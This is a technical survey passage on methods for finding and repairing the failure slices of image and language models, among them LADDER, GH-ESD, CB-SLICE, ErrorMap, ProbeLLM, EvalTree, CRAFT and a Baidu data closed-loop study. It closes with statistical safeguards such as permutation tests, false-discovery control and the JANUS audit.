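Some patterns are hard to express as tags. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, trained a classifier on images in which one class always had a yellow box to the left of a red one. The classifier relied on this arrangement, but tags for "yellow box" and "red box" would not reveal it. LADDER looks for such patterns in sentences. For a class such as collapsed lungs, it proceeds as follows:

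1. Translate the classifier's embeddings into a space shared by images and text, such as CLIP's. Average the embeddings of the images it classified correctly, and subtract the average for those it got wrong.
2. Retrieve the sentences closest to this difference from a collection of captions or medical reports. For collapsed lungs, many of them mention a chest drain.
3. Give the sentences to a language model, which suggests attributes that the classifier may depend on and writes several test sentences for each.
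4. Score every image in the class by its similarity to the test sentences. Images with low scores should lack the attribute. If the classifier's error on them is at least 10% higher than on the whole class, they form an error slice.

LADDER found that a classifier was right on about 98% of collapsed lungs with a drain and 31% of those without. This gap may be exaggerated, since a classifier of the same type was right on 60.3% of patients without a drain in the paper's repair experiments. One likely explanation is that LADDER scores images using the classifier's own embeddings. An X-ray that the classifier misjudged probably has an embedding unlike those of X-rays with drains, so LADDER may count it as having no drain even if it has one. The classifier's errors would then affect slice membership, which the reversed order should prevent.

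Ghosh and colleagues avoided this when they gave the language model patient records and image settings instead of captions, because the records identify who belongs to each group. They found that a breast cancer detector's accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and the rest.

LADDER also repairs the classifier. For each suspected attribute, it uses the similarity scores to guess which images have it, builds a balanced set of images with and without it, and refits the classifier's last layer. A new image goes to the version for the attribute it matches best. The table gives accuracy on the worst group:

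| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Last layer only | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (Waterbirds) | 69.1 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 91.4 |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | 62.2 | 88.1 | 87.1 | 88.9 |
| Collapsed lungs | 60.3 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| Breast cancer (RSNA) | 69.8 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 76.4 |
| Breast abnormalities (VinDr) | 45.6 | 67.1 | 68.1 | 82.5 |

LADDER's main achievement is that, without group labels, it matched or beat methods that need them. Its lead on the bird and hair data is too small to mean much. In Alavi's comparison, refitting the last layer with group labels did slightly better on both datasets than LADDER did here. LADDER's lead on medical images is larger.

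LADDER's results on chest X-rays were worse when language models wrote the descriptions than when it used real radiology reports. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that LADDER depends on good text and can inherit biases from the models it uses. They want clinicians to check the suspected attributes before any repair, so the outcome depends partly on the clinicians' judgement.

### Tying hypotheses to parts of an image

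A detector may miss one of 20 objects in a street scene. If an evaluation marks the whole image as a failure, it associates the properties of the other 19 objects with the error. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks each hypothesis against a single object or region. Each hypothesis is written as a phrase, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", because separate tags for "bicycle" and "occluded" leave out what is in front of the bicycle.

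GH-ESD gets its hypotheses from two sources. A language model lists conditions that usually make the task difficult, and other hypotheses come from features that recur in descriptions of image regions. A model that reads both images and text then looks at each marked region and answers whether the hypothesis fits. GH-ESD turns its preference for "yes" into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

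Here z_yes and z_no are the model's logits for "yes" and "no". If z_yes is 2 higher than z_no, the score is 0.88.

These models sometimes report things that aren't in the image, so GH-ESD also tests whether errors become more common as the score rises. It sorts the objects with scores above 0.5, moves a window along the list and fits a straight line to the errors in each window. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2.

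This test is weak in small windows, which can hold as few as five objects. Suppose five objects have scores of 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and the detector misses only the last. That single error produces a slope of 4, 20 times the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation, which had to be both strong and statistically significant. It identified true hypotheses about equally well (F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.77) and seems the safer choice.

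Existing benchmarks label whole images, so GH-ESD was tested on a new one that labels individual objects. To build it, three researchers studied the mistakes of four detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, on about 12,000 images and defined 42 kinds of failure. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours marking the objects that fitted each kind. For the detection failures, an average of 73% of the top ten objects in GH-ESD's best-matching slice fitted the failure, compared with 63% for HiBug2. GH-ESD also produced 102 slices, compared with HiBug2's 3,666, so an engineer would have far fewer to read.

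The benchmark is easier than real use because Zhang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside the defined failures with the correct answer. A real detector also makes scattered errors that fit no pattern. In a further comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 74% of GH-ESD's slices and 36% of HiBug2's as matching a true failure. The same model had generated GH-ESD's hypotheses, so its classifications may be biased towards their wording.

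The repair test covered one slice, bicycles partly hidden by a person. Fine-tuning a detector on all images with bicycles raised its average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Using a version of group DRO to give extra weight to images that matched the slice raised it to 33.6. This gain is large, but a fair test of the slice would also apply the same weighting to a different set of bicycle images.

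When Zhang and colleagues repaired bird classifiers, the choice of slice-finding method hardly mattered. Accuracy on the worst group was 90.4% with GH-ESD, 89.8% with Domino and 89.6% with LADDER, and these differences were within the reported uncertainty. For hair colour, GH-ESD and LADDER reached about 88% and Domino 83%. Zhang and colleagues also point out that GH-ESD can't find a failure that is rare in the evaluation data, and that its list of hypotheses may be incomplete.

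### Slices from the concepts a model uses

In the methods so far, a separate model describes the failing slice, and its description may name something that the tested model doesn't use. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by analysing concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts a list of concepts, such as whether a bird is medium-sized, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone.

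CB-SLICE takes the validation images that the model got wrong and estimates how strongly each concept affects the prediction. If the model gives a concept a probability of c, its influence is

(1 − c) × D₀ + c × D₁

where D₀ measures how much the predicted class probabilities change when someone sets the concept to "absent", and D₁ does the same for "present". CB-SLICE groups the errors by their values on the most influential concepts. It then describes each group by the concepts that matter most for membership.

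One slice contained land birds that the model had mistaken for water birds. CB-SLICE showed that the model had wrongly predicted "medium size" for these birds. About 94% of medium-sized birds in the data are water birds, so this mistake pushed the model towards the wrong class. The more obvious explanation, a water background, fits less well because the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water.

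The concepts also help an engineer choose a repair. In a test where the model added two handwritten digits, one slice contained images in which it had read a 3 as a 2. Konforti and colleagues suggest training on altered images that make 2s and 3s easier to tell apart. In another slice, the model had correctly read both digits as 1 but given the wrong sum. In the training data, 90% of pairs of ones were red and few were grey, so the model needed more grey pairs. Konforti and colleagues did not test these repairs.

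CB-SLICE recovered planted failures better than other methods in nearly every comparison. On Waterbirds, 78% to 83% of the top ten images in its best-matching slices were correct, compared with 53% to 72% for Domino and at most 25% for HiBug2. But in all four datasets, the concepts supplied to the model included the property that defined the planted failure, such as the background behind the birds. A real failure may involve a property that nobody has included. Zhang and colleagues measured 100% for Domino on their own version of the Waterbirds test, so scores from different papers are not comparable.

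CB-SLICE groups only errors, so it doesn't follow the reversed order either. An engineer still has to find every image with the concepts that describe a slice and measure the error on all of them.

Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that CB-SLICE requires complete and accurate concept labels and a specially trained concept model. If a company uses an ordinary network, CB-SLICE explains the errors of the concept model instead, which may fail for different reasons than the network does.

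### Grouping wrong answers by the type of mistake

Language models write out their answers, often with the reasoning, so evaluators can look at what went wrong in each one. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, group wrong answers by the mistake they contain. Their method, ErrorMap, gives a language model the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. That model lists the steps a correct answer requires, checks whether the wrong answer carries out each one, finds the first major error, and writes a short label for it.

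ErrorMap next sorts the labels into categories. The language model proposes categories from a first batch of labels, revises them as it reads more batches, and then assigns every error to one category. It can repeat this within a category to get narrower ones.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues built ErrorAtlas, a general list of error types, from the answers of 83 models on 35 datasets. They analysed 7,049 failures, about a tenth of the total, and identified 17 types. The most common were logical reasoning errors, followed by omissions of something the question required and computation errors. Rarer types include unjustified refusals and mistakes in converting units.

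Models often failed questions for reasons other than lacking the skill the test was meant to measure. On three difficult reasoning benchmarks, about 44% of errors had little to do with reasoning. The models had miscalculated, miscounted or left out part of the answer. Many of the models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now old, so current models may make these mistakes in different proportions.

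Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that the 17 types covered 95.2% of the errors. They also had a second language model choose between an error's assigned category and a random alternative, and it picked the assigned one 92% of the time. That is an easy test, since guessing would score 50% and a random alternative is often obviously wrong. They then compared ErrorMap with human labels for GPT-4o's mistakes on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The proportions were similar, but that doesn't show that the people and ErrorMap agreed on individual answers.

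One of the paper's examples shows how uncertain a label can be. A model had to count the regions that nine planes divide space into, and answered 166 instead of 48. ErrorMap attributed the error to using the formula for planes in general position, where no two are parallel and no more than three meet at a point. But that formula, (n³ + 5n + 6)/6, gives 130 for nine planes, so the model must have made another mistake as well or instead. ErrorMap classified the case as a computation error, although a wrong assumption about the planes could equally count as faulty reasoning.

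Slices defined by a type of mistake can't be compared by error rate, because every example in them is an error. Suppose 60 of a model's 200 errors are counting mistakes. Its error rate on counting is 60% if 100 questions required counting and 2% if 3,000 did. A slice's share of all errors can also mislead when people compare versions of a model. If an update removed 100 formatting errors and changed nothing else, counting mistakes would rise from 30% to 60% of all errors.

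To calculate an error rate, an evaluator needs a capability slice, which is a group of test questions that call on the same skill or operation. The slice includes the questions the model answered correctly, and people can assign a new question to it before the model answers. Knowing the type of mistake gives a better idea of what to repair. If a model fails counting questions because it miscounts, a counting tool might help, but the tool would not help if the model misreads the questions. An engineer can combine slices and mistake types by starting from a common mistake, describing the questions in which it could occur, and having a language model find all of those questions.

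### Searching for new questions that a model fails

A fixed test set may contain too few questions of the kind a model gets wrong. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, describe a system that writes new questions. It starts with questions from an existing benchmark and builds a tree in which each new question develops from an earlier one. The system can move to a topic it has not yet covered or make small changes to a question to see whether the model being tested also fails on similar ones. A language model writes the questions and can search the web or run Python code to find the correct answers.

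To decide which branch to extend, ProbeLLM gives each one a score:

failure rate + β × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of questions already tried from that branch, N is the number tried from the point where the branches split, and β sets how much to favour less explored branches. Suppose the model failed 12 of 20 questions in one branch and 1 of 4 in another. With β = 1, the scores are 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00 and 0.25 + 0.89 = 1.14. ProbeLLM tries the second branch next, because four questions are too few to dismiss it.

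Huang and colleagues ran the system on 12 models. When the search started from questions in five benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B failed 71% to 90% of the new questions and DeepSeek V3.2 failed 36% to 46%. The search deliberately returns to topics where a model has already made mistakes, so these figures measure how well the search finds failures, not how often the models fail in normal use.

ProbeLLM then groups the failures. A language model describes what was wrong with each answer, and the system embeds the question and this description together, so that different mistakes on the same topic can end up in different groups. To name a group, the language model reads a few typical failures. It also reads failures at the group's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These successes serve the same purpose as the counterexamples that Johnson and colleagues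 proposed, but a few of them aren't enough to estimate the error rate for all questions that fit the group's description.

The groups were smaller and more numerous than those from the benchmarks' own failures. For Llama 3.1 8B, ProbeLLM found 19 groups and the benchmarks gave 4. Few groups contained failures from both sources, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that ProbeLLM found new weaknesses. Writing style could explain part of the separation, since a language model wrote all the new questions. In the five models with reported figures, 32% to 51% of the failures didn't fit into any group.

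GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, graded the answers and described the errors in the main experiments, so a mistake about the correct answer could pass through every stage. To limit this risk, ProbeLLM uses only questions with definite answers. Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers confirmed the quality of the questions, the grading and the groups. Each question cost less than 10 cents.

Huang and colleagues also trained two models on the failures. Both improved on a test set of error-prone questions, and the gains were largest with 150 to 200 training examples. More examples brought smaller gains or a slight decline, possibly because the added examples repeated the same few mistakes. Scores on ordinary benchmark questions stayed about the same.

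## Training data aimed at a language model's weaknesses, 2025 to 2026

ProbeLLM's developers trained two models on questions that a search had found difficult for them. Most development teams start instead from a list of right and wrong answers on an existing benchmark. To turn that list into training data, they have to work out which skills the failed questions share, then find or write examples that use those skills. Slice Tuner can divide a budget between slices using their learning curves, but someone has to define the slices first. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used language models to define capability slices and tested whether data aimed at the weak slices helped more than the same amount of other data.

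### How EvalTree finds weak skills

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, arrange the questions of a benchmark in a tree of skills:

1. A language model reads each question and its correct solution, and writes a phrase for the skill required, such as analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.
2. An embedding model turns each phrase into an embedding.
3. K-means splits the questions into 2 to 10 groups, using whichever number separates them most clearly. It then splits each group in the same way until no clear division remains.
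4. Starting from the single questions and working upwards, the language model writes a description of each group that covers everything beneath it.

These steps don't use the tested model's answers, so each group contains both questions it answered correctly and questions it got wrong. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those about geometry with trigonometry.

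The user then chooses an accuracy threshold, and EvalTree looks for groups that fall significantly below it. With a threshold of 40%, a group of 20 questions is far enough below if the model got at most 3 right, and a group of 100 if it got at most 31 right. EvalTree reports a group only if every direct subgroup with at least 20 questions also falls significantly below the threshold. So if a model does badly on algebra as a whole but well on linear equations, EvalTree searches inside algebra instead of reporting all of it.

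Zeng and colleagues did not correct these tests for the number of groups, but when they sorted held-out questions into the tree, accuracy in the weak groups was generally below the threshold as well. They also simulated a model with ten planted weaknesses, each of which cut its chance of a right answer from 70% to 14% or less. EvalTree recovered the affected questions with an F1 of 0.75. A method that has a language model compare failed and solved questions scored 0.64, and a flat list of 20 skills scored 0.52.

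A group can also look weak because the scoring is faulty. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, EvalTree found a group of questions about sensitive communication on which GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. Many of the requests in the group were toxic. When only one of the two answers was toxic, voters chose it 87% of the time in this group, compared with 51% overall. Training GPT-4 to win more of these votes would have made it worse.

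### EvalTree against general-purpose questions

Zeng and colleagues tested the repair on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, which solved 48.7% of 1,000 MATH test questions before the training. Using 4,000 other MATH questions, EvalTree found nine weak skills. GPT-4o mini wrote each training question from a description of one weak skill and five of the 4,000 questions that required that skill, and it also wrote the answers. After training on 128 of these examples, Llama solved an average of 52.4% of the test questions across five training runs.

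For comparison, GPT-4o mini wrote 128 examples from a general description of mathematical reasoning. EvalTree raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, 2.5 times the gain from these examples, which must therefore have been about 1.5 points.

Part of EvalTree's advantage might come from requesting questions about any narrow skill, whether or not the model is weak at it, because narrow requests can produce more varied questions. Comparisons with two rival methods for finding weaknesses partly test this. Each method gave the same question writer nine specific skills, and the resulting models did worse than EvalTree's. Using nine skills picked at random from EvalTree's tree would test this more directly.

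Zeng and colleagues also trained Llama on 128 questions from the profiling set, again with answers from GPT-4o mini. These questions closely resemble the test because both come from the same benchmark, but Llama did slightly better when trained on EvalTree's synthetic, targeted questions. The profiling questions were both real and untargeted, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference mattered. Training on real questions from the nine weak groups would have separated the two effects.

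On a data-science coding test, EvalTree's examples raised another small model's accuracy from 29.2% to 36.9%. When Zeng and colleagues built the tree with a different clustering algorithm, accuracy reached only 33.4%, so almost half the gain depended on how the tree divided the questions. On MATH, the choice of algorithm made little difference.

### CRAFT's slices of rubric items

One question can require many skills. For example, an answer about a company's finances may use the right formula but take a number from the wrong line of the accounts. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds slices from rubric items, the separate requirements that a grader checks in each answer. The 20,443 items come from 1,161 legal and finance questions, about 18 per question.

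CRAFT uses a language model to rewrite each item as a general skill and groups the skills into a six-level tree. Another model then marks whether each of the tested model's answers passes each item.

CRAFT selects weak slices by their pass rate, starting with a very low limit and raising it until it has enough slices. Each slice must have more than 30 items. Once CRAFT selects a slice, it excludes the broader and narrower slices on the same branch. It does not test for significance, and the items in a slice are not independent, because several can come from the same answer.

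For each weak slice, a language model writes 40 new questions, and a teacher model answers them. Gupta and colleagues compared CRAFT with EvalTree, which groups whole questions, and with random selection, which starts from questions drawn at random from the same field. Each method had a target of 1,000 training examples and the same teacher. The table shows average scores on seven legal and six finance benchmarks:

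| Model | Legal, random | Legal, EvalTree | Legal, CRAFT | Finance, random | Finance, EvalTree | Finance, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |

CRAFT had the best average in seven of the eight comparisons. It beat random selection by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 0.7 for EvalTree. Gupta and colleagues conclude that rubric items are a better unit than whole questions. That may be right, but the published EvalTree also differs from CRAFT in how it builds its tree and picks weak groups, which could explain part of CRAFT's lead.

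CRAFT's smaller leads over EvalTree are doubtful. Gupta and colleagues ran each trained model several times, but the spread they report does not include variation from repeated training. In a separate test of CRAFT's design, the same method scored 50.4 instead of 53.0 on the legal benchmarks with Qwen3-4B, a difference of 2.6 points, which is larger than most of its leads over EvalTree.

The same test compared CRAFT, which can choose slices from any level, with two versions that were each restricted to one of the two finest levels. For Llama-3.1-8B on the legal benchmarks, the restricted versions scored 43.6 and 40.1, both below the 46.9 that random selection scored in the main results. Evidently, targeting weak slices can do worse than random selection if the slices are too narrow.

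The averages also hide large losses on some tasks. With Qwen3-8B, CRAFT scored 10 points higher than random selection on classifying financial sentiment but 12 points lower on questions that combine tables and text. The results tables omit the models' scores before training, so they show which data worked best but not whether any of it improved a model. Gupta and colleagues tested on outside benchmarks rather than the weak rubric slices, so it is unclear whether the targeted skills improved.

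### From a failing slice to a description of training text

EvalTree and CRAFT generate new examples. A company that trains a model from raw text may prefer to choose from what it already has, but it usually labels that text by source and subject, while its test results come as benchmark scores. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, developed labels to connect the two at the Chinese company Baidu. They describe each test question in four ways:

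| Part of the label | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background condition | The information the answer depends on | A whole passage |
| Task type | What the question asks for | Understanding the passage |
| Solving operation | The steps needed to reach the answer | Combining evidence |
| Output constraint | The form and scoring of the answer | Exact match |

Li and colleagues defined 11 task types and 19 solving operations as labels for questions, and a question can have several operations. Two language models independently labelled questions from 16 benchmarks, and people settled the disagreements. Questions with similar labels form a capability slice, whichever benchmark they come from.

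A second set of labels describes training text by its content, its structure, the operations it demonstrates and how clean and informative it is. Four rules link the two sets. A question's subject maps to text on the same subject, and the form of its material, such as a table or a dialogue, maps to text in the same form. The amount of context a question needs maps to how far apart related facts are in the text. The operations needed to solve a question map to broader groups, so counting, arithmetic, writing equations and manipulating symbols all map to text with quantitative or symbolic reasoning.

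Some properties of test questions, such as a required answer format, have no match in raw text. When the rules for raw text don't cover a slice, a language model suggests what to look for and a person reviews the suggestion. Question-and-answer examples are simpler to match because they can carry the same labels as the test questions. Li and colleagues tested only question-and-answer examples, so the rules for raw text remain a proposal.

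*GoalCover* (April 2026) instead looks for gaps in the training data before anyone has measured a failure. Like a sparse bin in regression, such a gap is only a suspected weakness until someone tests the model on the missing skill.

### A failure that new data would not have fixed

Li and colleagues first applied their labels to a model that had just trained on another 200 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Its scores rose on 15 of the 16 benchmarks, but its accuracy on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 47.3% to 25.1%. A team that looked only at the benchmark's name might have bought reasoning data to reverse the drop.

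The slices by output constraint suggested another cause. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions had fallen from 47.5% to 21.2%, a surprisingly large drop for a task where the model only has to name an option. Li and colleagues then read the answers to the questions with a fixed set of options. The model's answers began with the correct option 69% of the time, up from 50%. But the model often kept writing after that, sometimes starting a new web page, and the scorer accepted only exact matches.

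The training program had ignored errors on the end-of-document marker, so the model had not learned when to stop. Li and colleagues fixed this and repeated the training with the same data. BBH accuracy rose to 66.4%, but the share of answers that began with the correct option stayed at 69%, which confirms that the repair taught the model when to stop but did not improve its reasoning.

### Choosing 10 billion tokens for weak operations

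In a second case, the labels did point to the data. A model from the same project was weak at mathematics, and Li and colleagues sliced its results on 9,304 questions from three benchmarks. The model correctly answered 74% of questions that needed only arithmetic, 34% of those that needed counting, 26% of those that involved boundary cases and 24% of those that required tracking several constraints.

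They then scored single operations, pairs and triples to decide which to target:

score = log(1 + n) × √(n/(n + 50)) × (excess error + pair drop + triple drop)

Here n is the number of questions. The excess error is the slice's error rate minus the overall error rate. The pair drop is the relative fall in accuracy when a second operation joins the first. The triple drop measures how far accuracy on three combined operations falls below what the two pair drops would predict. Each term counts as zero if it is negative or does not apply.

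The model answered 49.1% of questions with arithmetic correctly, but about 23.9% of those that also required constraint tracking, a pair drop of 51%. This drop mostly reflects how hard constraint-tracking questions are, because almost every question involves arithmetic and accuracy on all questions with constraint tracking was 24.4%. Li and colleagues instead take such drops as evidence that the model struggles to combine operations. The published formula also measures excess error from 0 to 1 but the two drops in per cent. Unless the program converts them to the same scale, excess error hardly counts. In this example it is 0.25, while the pair drop is 51.

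Li and colleagues trained the model on 10 billion tokens drawn from a 15-billion-token pool of synthetic mathematics questions with answers. Each example's chance of selection depended on the score of the most specific weak combination it contained, and no example could appear more than twice. They trained a control model on 10 billion tokens drawn from the same pool without this weighting.

Both models trained on 100 billion tokens, half of them general text, 30% mathematics and 20% code. Their training data differed only in the 10 billion tokens drawn from a pool of 15 billion. An unweighted draw of that size already includes about two-thirds of each kind of material in the pool, and each example could appear at most twice, so the weighting could at most triple the amount of any one kind.

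### Pass@128 in problems and attempts

The clearest improvement was on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. Li and colleagues measured it mainly by Pass@128, the share of problems for which at least one of 128 independent attempts is right. This measure is generous, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 (1 − 0.99¹²⁸). Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that are right.

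| Test | Measure | Before training | Unweighted data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Pass@1 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.73% |
| | Pass@16 | 0.83% | 0.83% | 8.65% |
| | Pass@128 | 6.67% | 6.67% | 26.67% |
| AIME 2026 | Pass@1 | 0% | 0.08% | 0.47% |
| | Pass@16 | 0% | 1.20% | 6.32% |
| | Pass@128 | 0% | 6.67% | 26.67% |
| MATH500 | Pass@1 | 7.47% | 7.33% | 7.97% |
| | Pass@128 | 76.0% | 77.2% | 81.0% |

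Each year's test has 30 problems, so 6.67% is two problems and 26.67% is eight. The paper's summary reports a rise from 0 to 26.67% on AIME 2026, but the model trained on unweighted data solved two problems that year. Targeting therefore raised the number solved from two to eight in both years.

Even after training on targeted data, the model was right in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. The scores are consistent with 128 attempts at each of the 30 problems, or 3,840 attempts on each year's exam. The number of right attempts rose from 2 with unweighted data to 28 with targeted data on AIME 2025, and from 3 to 18 on AIME 2026. On AIME 2025, the improved model cannot have solved any one problem more than 21 times out of 128, because the other seven problems it solved account for at least one right attempt each. Anyone using the model would need a way to recognise the rare right answer.

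AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get about four of 3,840 attempts right and solve three or four problems by Pass@128. The models without targeted data did no better than that. The 28 and 18 right attempts with targeted data are far more than guessing would produce, so targeting probably helped, but some of the eight problems may still have been solved by luck. Checking the written reasoning behind the right answers would show whether they were.

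The gains on ordinary benchmarks were much smaller. Compared with unweighted data, targeted data raised accuracy by 0.7 points on MathQA and 0.3 on MATH, and lowered it by 1.3 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Each figure comes from one training run, and differences this small could change with another run.

### Whether the targeted slices improved

Li and colleagues also measured performance on the slices they had targeted. On the three ordinary mathematics benchmarks, the ten highest-scoring pairs of operations improved by an average of 0.16 points compared with unweighted data, and the ten highest-scoring triples by 0.19. Five of the pairs and eight of the triples improved. Constraint tracking, the highest-scoring single operation, got 0.2 points worse.

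On MATH500 with 128 attempts, the pairs improved by 3.6 points on average and the triples by 4.5, and 19 of these 20 slices improved. The slices overlap heavily, so this is much weaker evidence than 19 independent improvements would be. Some slices are also small, such as counting, where a gain of 8.1 points means only five more of the 62 questions were solved.

Li and colleagues conclude that the improvement is concentrated on the operations they targeted. Their figures do not support this, because the rest of the test improved about as much. MATH500 as a whole rose by 3.8 points, more than the average pair and slightly less than the average triple. The size-weighted average of the three ordinary benchmarks rose by about 0.2 points, also about the same as the targeted slices.

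The difficulty of the examples could explain the results equally well. The sampling method prioritizes examples that combine three operations, which are probably harder than average, and harder mathematics examples might improve a model whatever its weaknesses. A control that chose examples by difficulty alone, or by a different model's weaknesses, would show whether the diagnosis mattered.

### Diagnosis, extra data, teacher and test

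An improvement after targeted training can have four sources: the diagnosis, the extra data, a stronger teacher, and questions that resemble the test. Each experiment separates some of them:

| Source of the gain | EvalTree | CRAFT | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Partly separated, by rival diagnoses | Mixed with the effect of more specific requests | Mixed with the difficulty of the examples |
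| Extra data | Separated, by equal amounts | Separated, by an equal target | Separated, by a fixed token budget |
| Stronger teacher | The same for every method | The same for every method | One pool of examples for both models |
| Closeness to the test | High, from the same benchmark | Low, from other benchmarks and formats | Lower for AIME than for MATH500 |

In the *EvalTree* experiment on MATH, training on general-purpose examples, without a diagnosis, raised the score by about 1.5 points. Targeting weak skills and supplying example questions that illustrated them together added another 2.2 points. The experiment cannot show how much of the 1.5 points came from the extra data and how much from the teacher, because GPT-4o mini answered every added example. Comparing this result with one from training Llama on its own answers to the same questions would have measured the teacher's contribution.

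Using the same teacher model for every method makes a comparison fair, but the results still depend on the teacher. A teacher can help most where it is more accurate than the student. If it shares the student's weakness, it will generate training examples with wrong answers, and a correct diagnosis will look useless. Measuring the teacher's accuracy on each weak slice before generating data would reveal this problem with little extra work.

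*CRAFT* is the best evidence that targeted data can improve a model's results on tests other than the one used to diagnose it, because its benchmarks share neither questions nor answer formats with the rubric data. The closed-loop study controls the data most tightly. None of the three experiments trained a model on skills it was already good at, which would be the simplest test of whether finding its weak skills is worth the effort.

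### Choosing which slices to rerun

Training on one set of skills can damage others, as the drop on GSM8K may show. A team therefore has to retest the other slices, as it would after changing a prompt or another part of the pipeline. CASPER (August 2026), described earlier, limits the amount of testing by first running only a few cases from each group.

Suppose an agent used to succeed on 90% of the cases in each group. The team reruns five cases per group and investigates any group with at least three failures. If the success rate in a group has fallen to 30%, the team will notice 84% of the time, and it will investigate an unchanged group less than 1% of the time. But if the rate has fallen only to 80%, the team will notice just 6% of the time. A few runs per group are enough to find a skill that has collapsed. Detecting a loss like the 1.3 points on GSM8K, about 17 of 1,319 questions,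 would require a much larger test.

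## Statistical checks on slices found by search, 2024 to 2026

A team that retests many slices will usually begin repairs with the one that did worst. That slice's measured error rate is probably too high, because a slice can come out worst partly through bad luck. Suppose 4,000 test cases fall into 100 slices of 40, and the model's true error rate is 20% in every slice. A typical slice has eight errors, but the worst will have about 15, an error rate of 37.5%. The usual 95% interval for that slice runs from 22.5% to 52.5%, which excludes the true rate. On 40 new cases from that slice, the model would make about eight errors. If the team had retrained the model before this second test, the retraining would seem to have nearly halved the error rate even if it had no effect.

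Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) explains that it is worst when many candidates are close together. The Bonferroni correction widens the interval to allow for all 100 slices, which here gives 11% to 64%. Zrnic and Fithian's correction allows mainly for the slices that could plausibly have come out worst. If one slice had a true error rate of 80% and the rest 20%, this correction would leave its interval almost as narrow as the uncorrected one.

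### From a list of candidates to a confirmed slice

A search that tests its own findings can combine four standard safeguards:

1. Fix the list of candidate slices before looking at the errors, including cut-offs such as how many words make a question "long". Trying several cut-offs and keeping the best is another search, which later corrections would not count.
2. On one part of the data, the discovery set, use a permutation test to find how often chance alone would produce each candidate's gap.
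3. Correct for the number of candidates.
4. Measure the surviving gaps again on a holdout set.

A permutation test keeps the errors where they are and reassigns the slice labels at random. Suppose a model gets 6 of 20 questions wrong, and 4 of those errors fall in a slice of five questions. Of the 15,504 ways to choose five questions from 20, only 216 include at least four of the errors, so the p-value is 216/15,504, or 1.4%. With larger sets, a computer can calculate the probability from a formula or estimate it from thousands of random shuffles.

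For the third step, auditors often use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, described earlier with Slice Finder. Suppose the four smallest p-values among ten candidates are 0.001, 0.008, 0.033 and 0.036, and the rest are above 0.2. With a 10% limit on the expected share of false discoveries, the first four thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The procedure accepts all four candidates because the fourth p-value is below its threshold, even though the third is above its threshold. The Bonferroni correction would apply a threshold of 0.01 to every candidate and accept only the first two.

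### The JANUS audit of Claude Haiku 4.5

Repantis and colleagues built a similar procedure, called JANUS, and used it to audit Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. JANUS replaces the p-values with decoys, which are copies of the candidate properties with their yes/no labels shuffled across the questions. At any given size of gap, it estimates the share of false discoveries as

(L/K) × D/R

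where L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, and R and D the numbers of each that reach that size. Suppose 6 of 10 properties and 12 of 200 decoys reach it. Chance would then account for about 10 × 12/200 = 0.6 of the six, or 10%. JANUS chooses the smallest gap that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It confirms a property if the gap on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 points.

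The first test had a known difficulty built in. Each of 160 questions asked for a renewal code in a document full of tables. Half needed a single lookup from project to code, and half needed a chain of three, from project to vendor to subsidiary to code. Some questions also named a staff badge instead of a project, which added two lookups. The model got 102 questions right. Its error rate was 65% on questions with the three-lookup chain and 7.5% on the rest, and it several times gave the vendor's or subsidiary's code instead of completing the chain.

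JANUS confirmed six of the ten listed properties. The gaps are in percentage points:

| Property | Error with it | Error without it | Gap, discovery | Gap, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | 67 | 48 |
| Long chain and indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | 55 | 42 |
| Long chain, indirect question and confusing rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | 44 | 34 |
| Long chain and confusing rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | 27 | 42 |
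| Long chain in running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | 27 | 30 |
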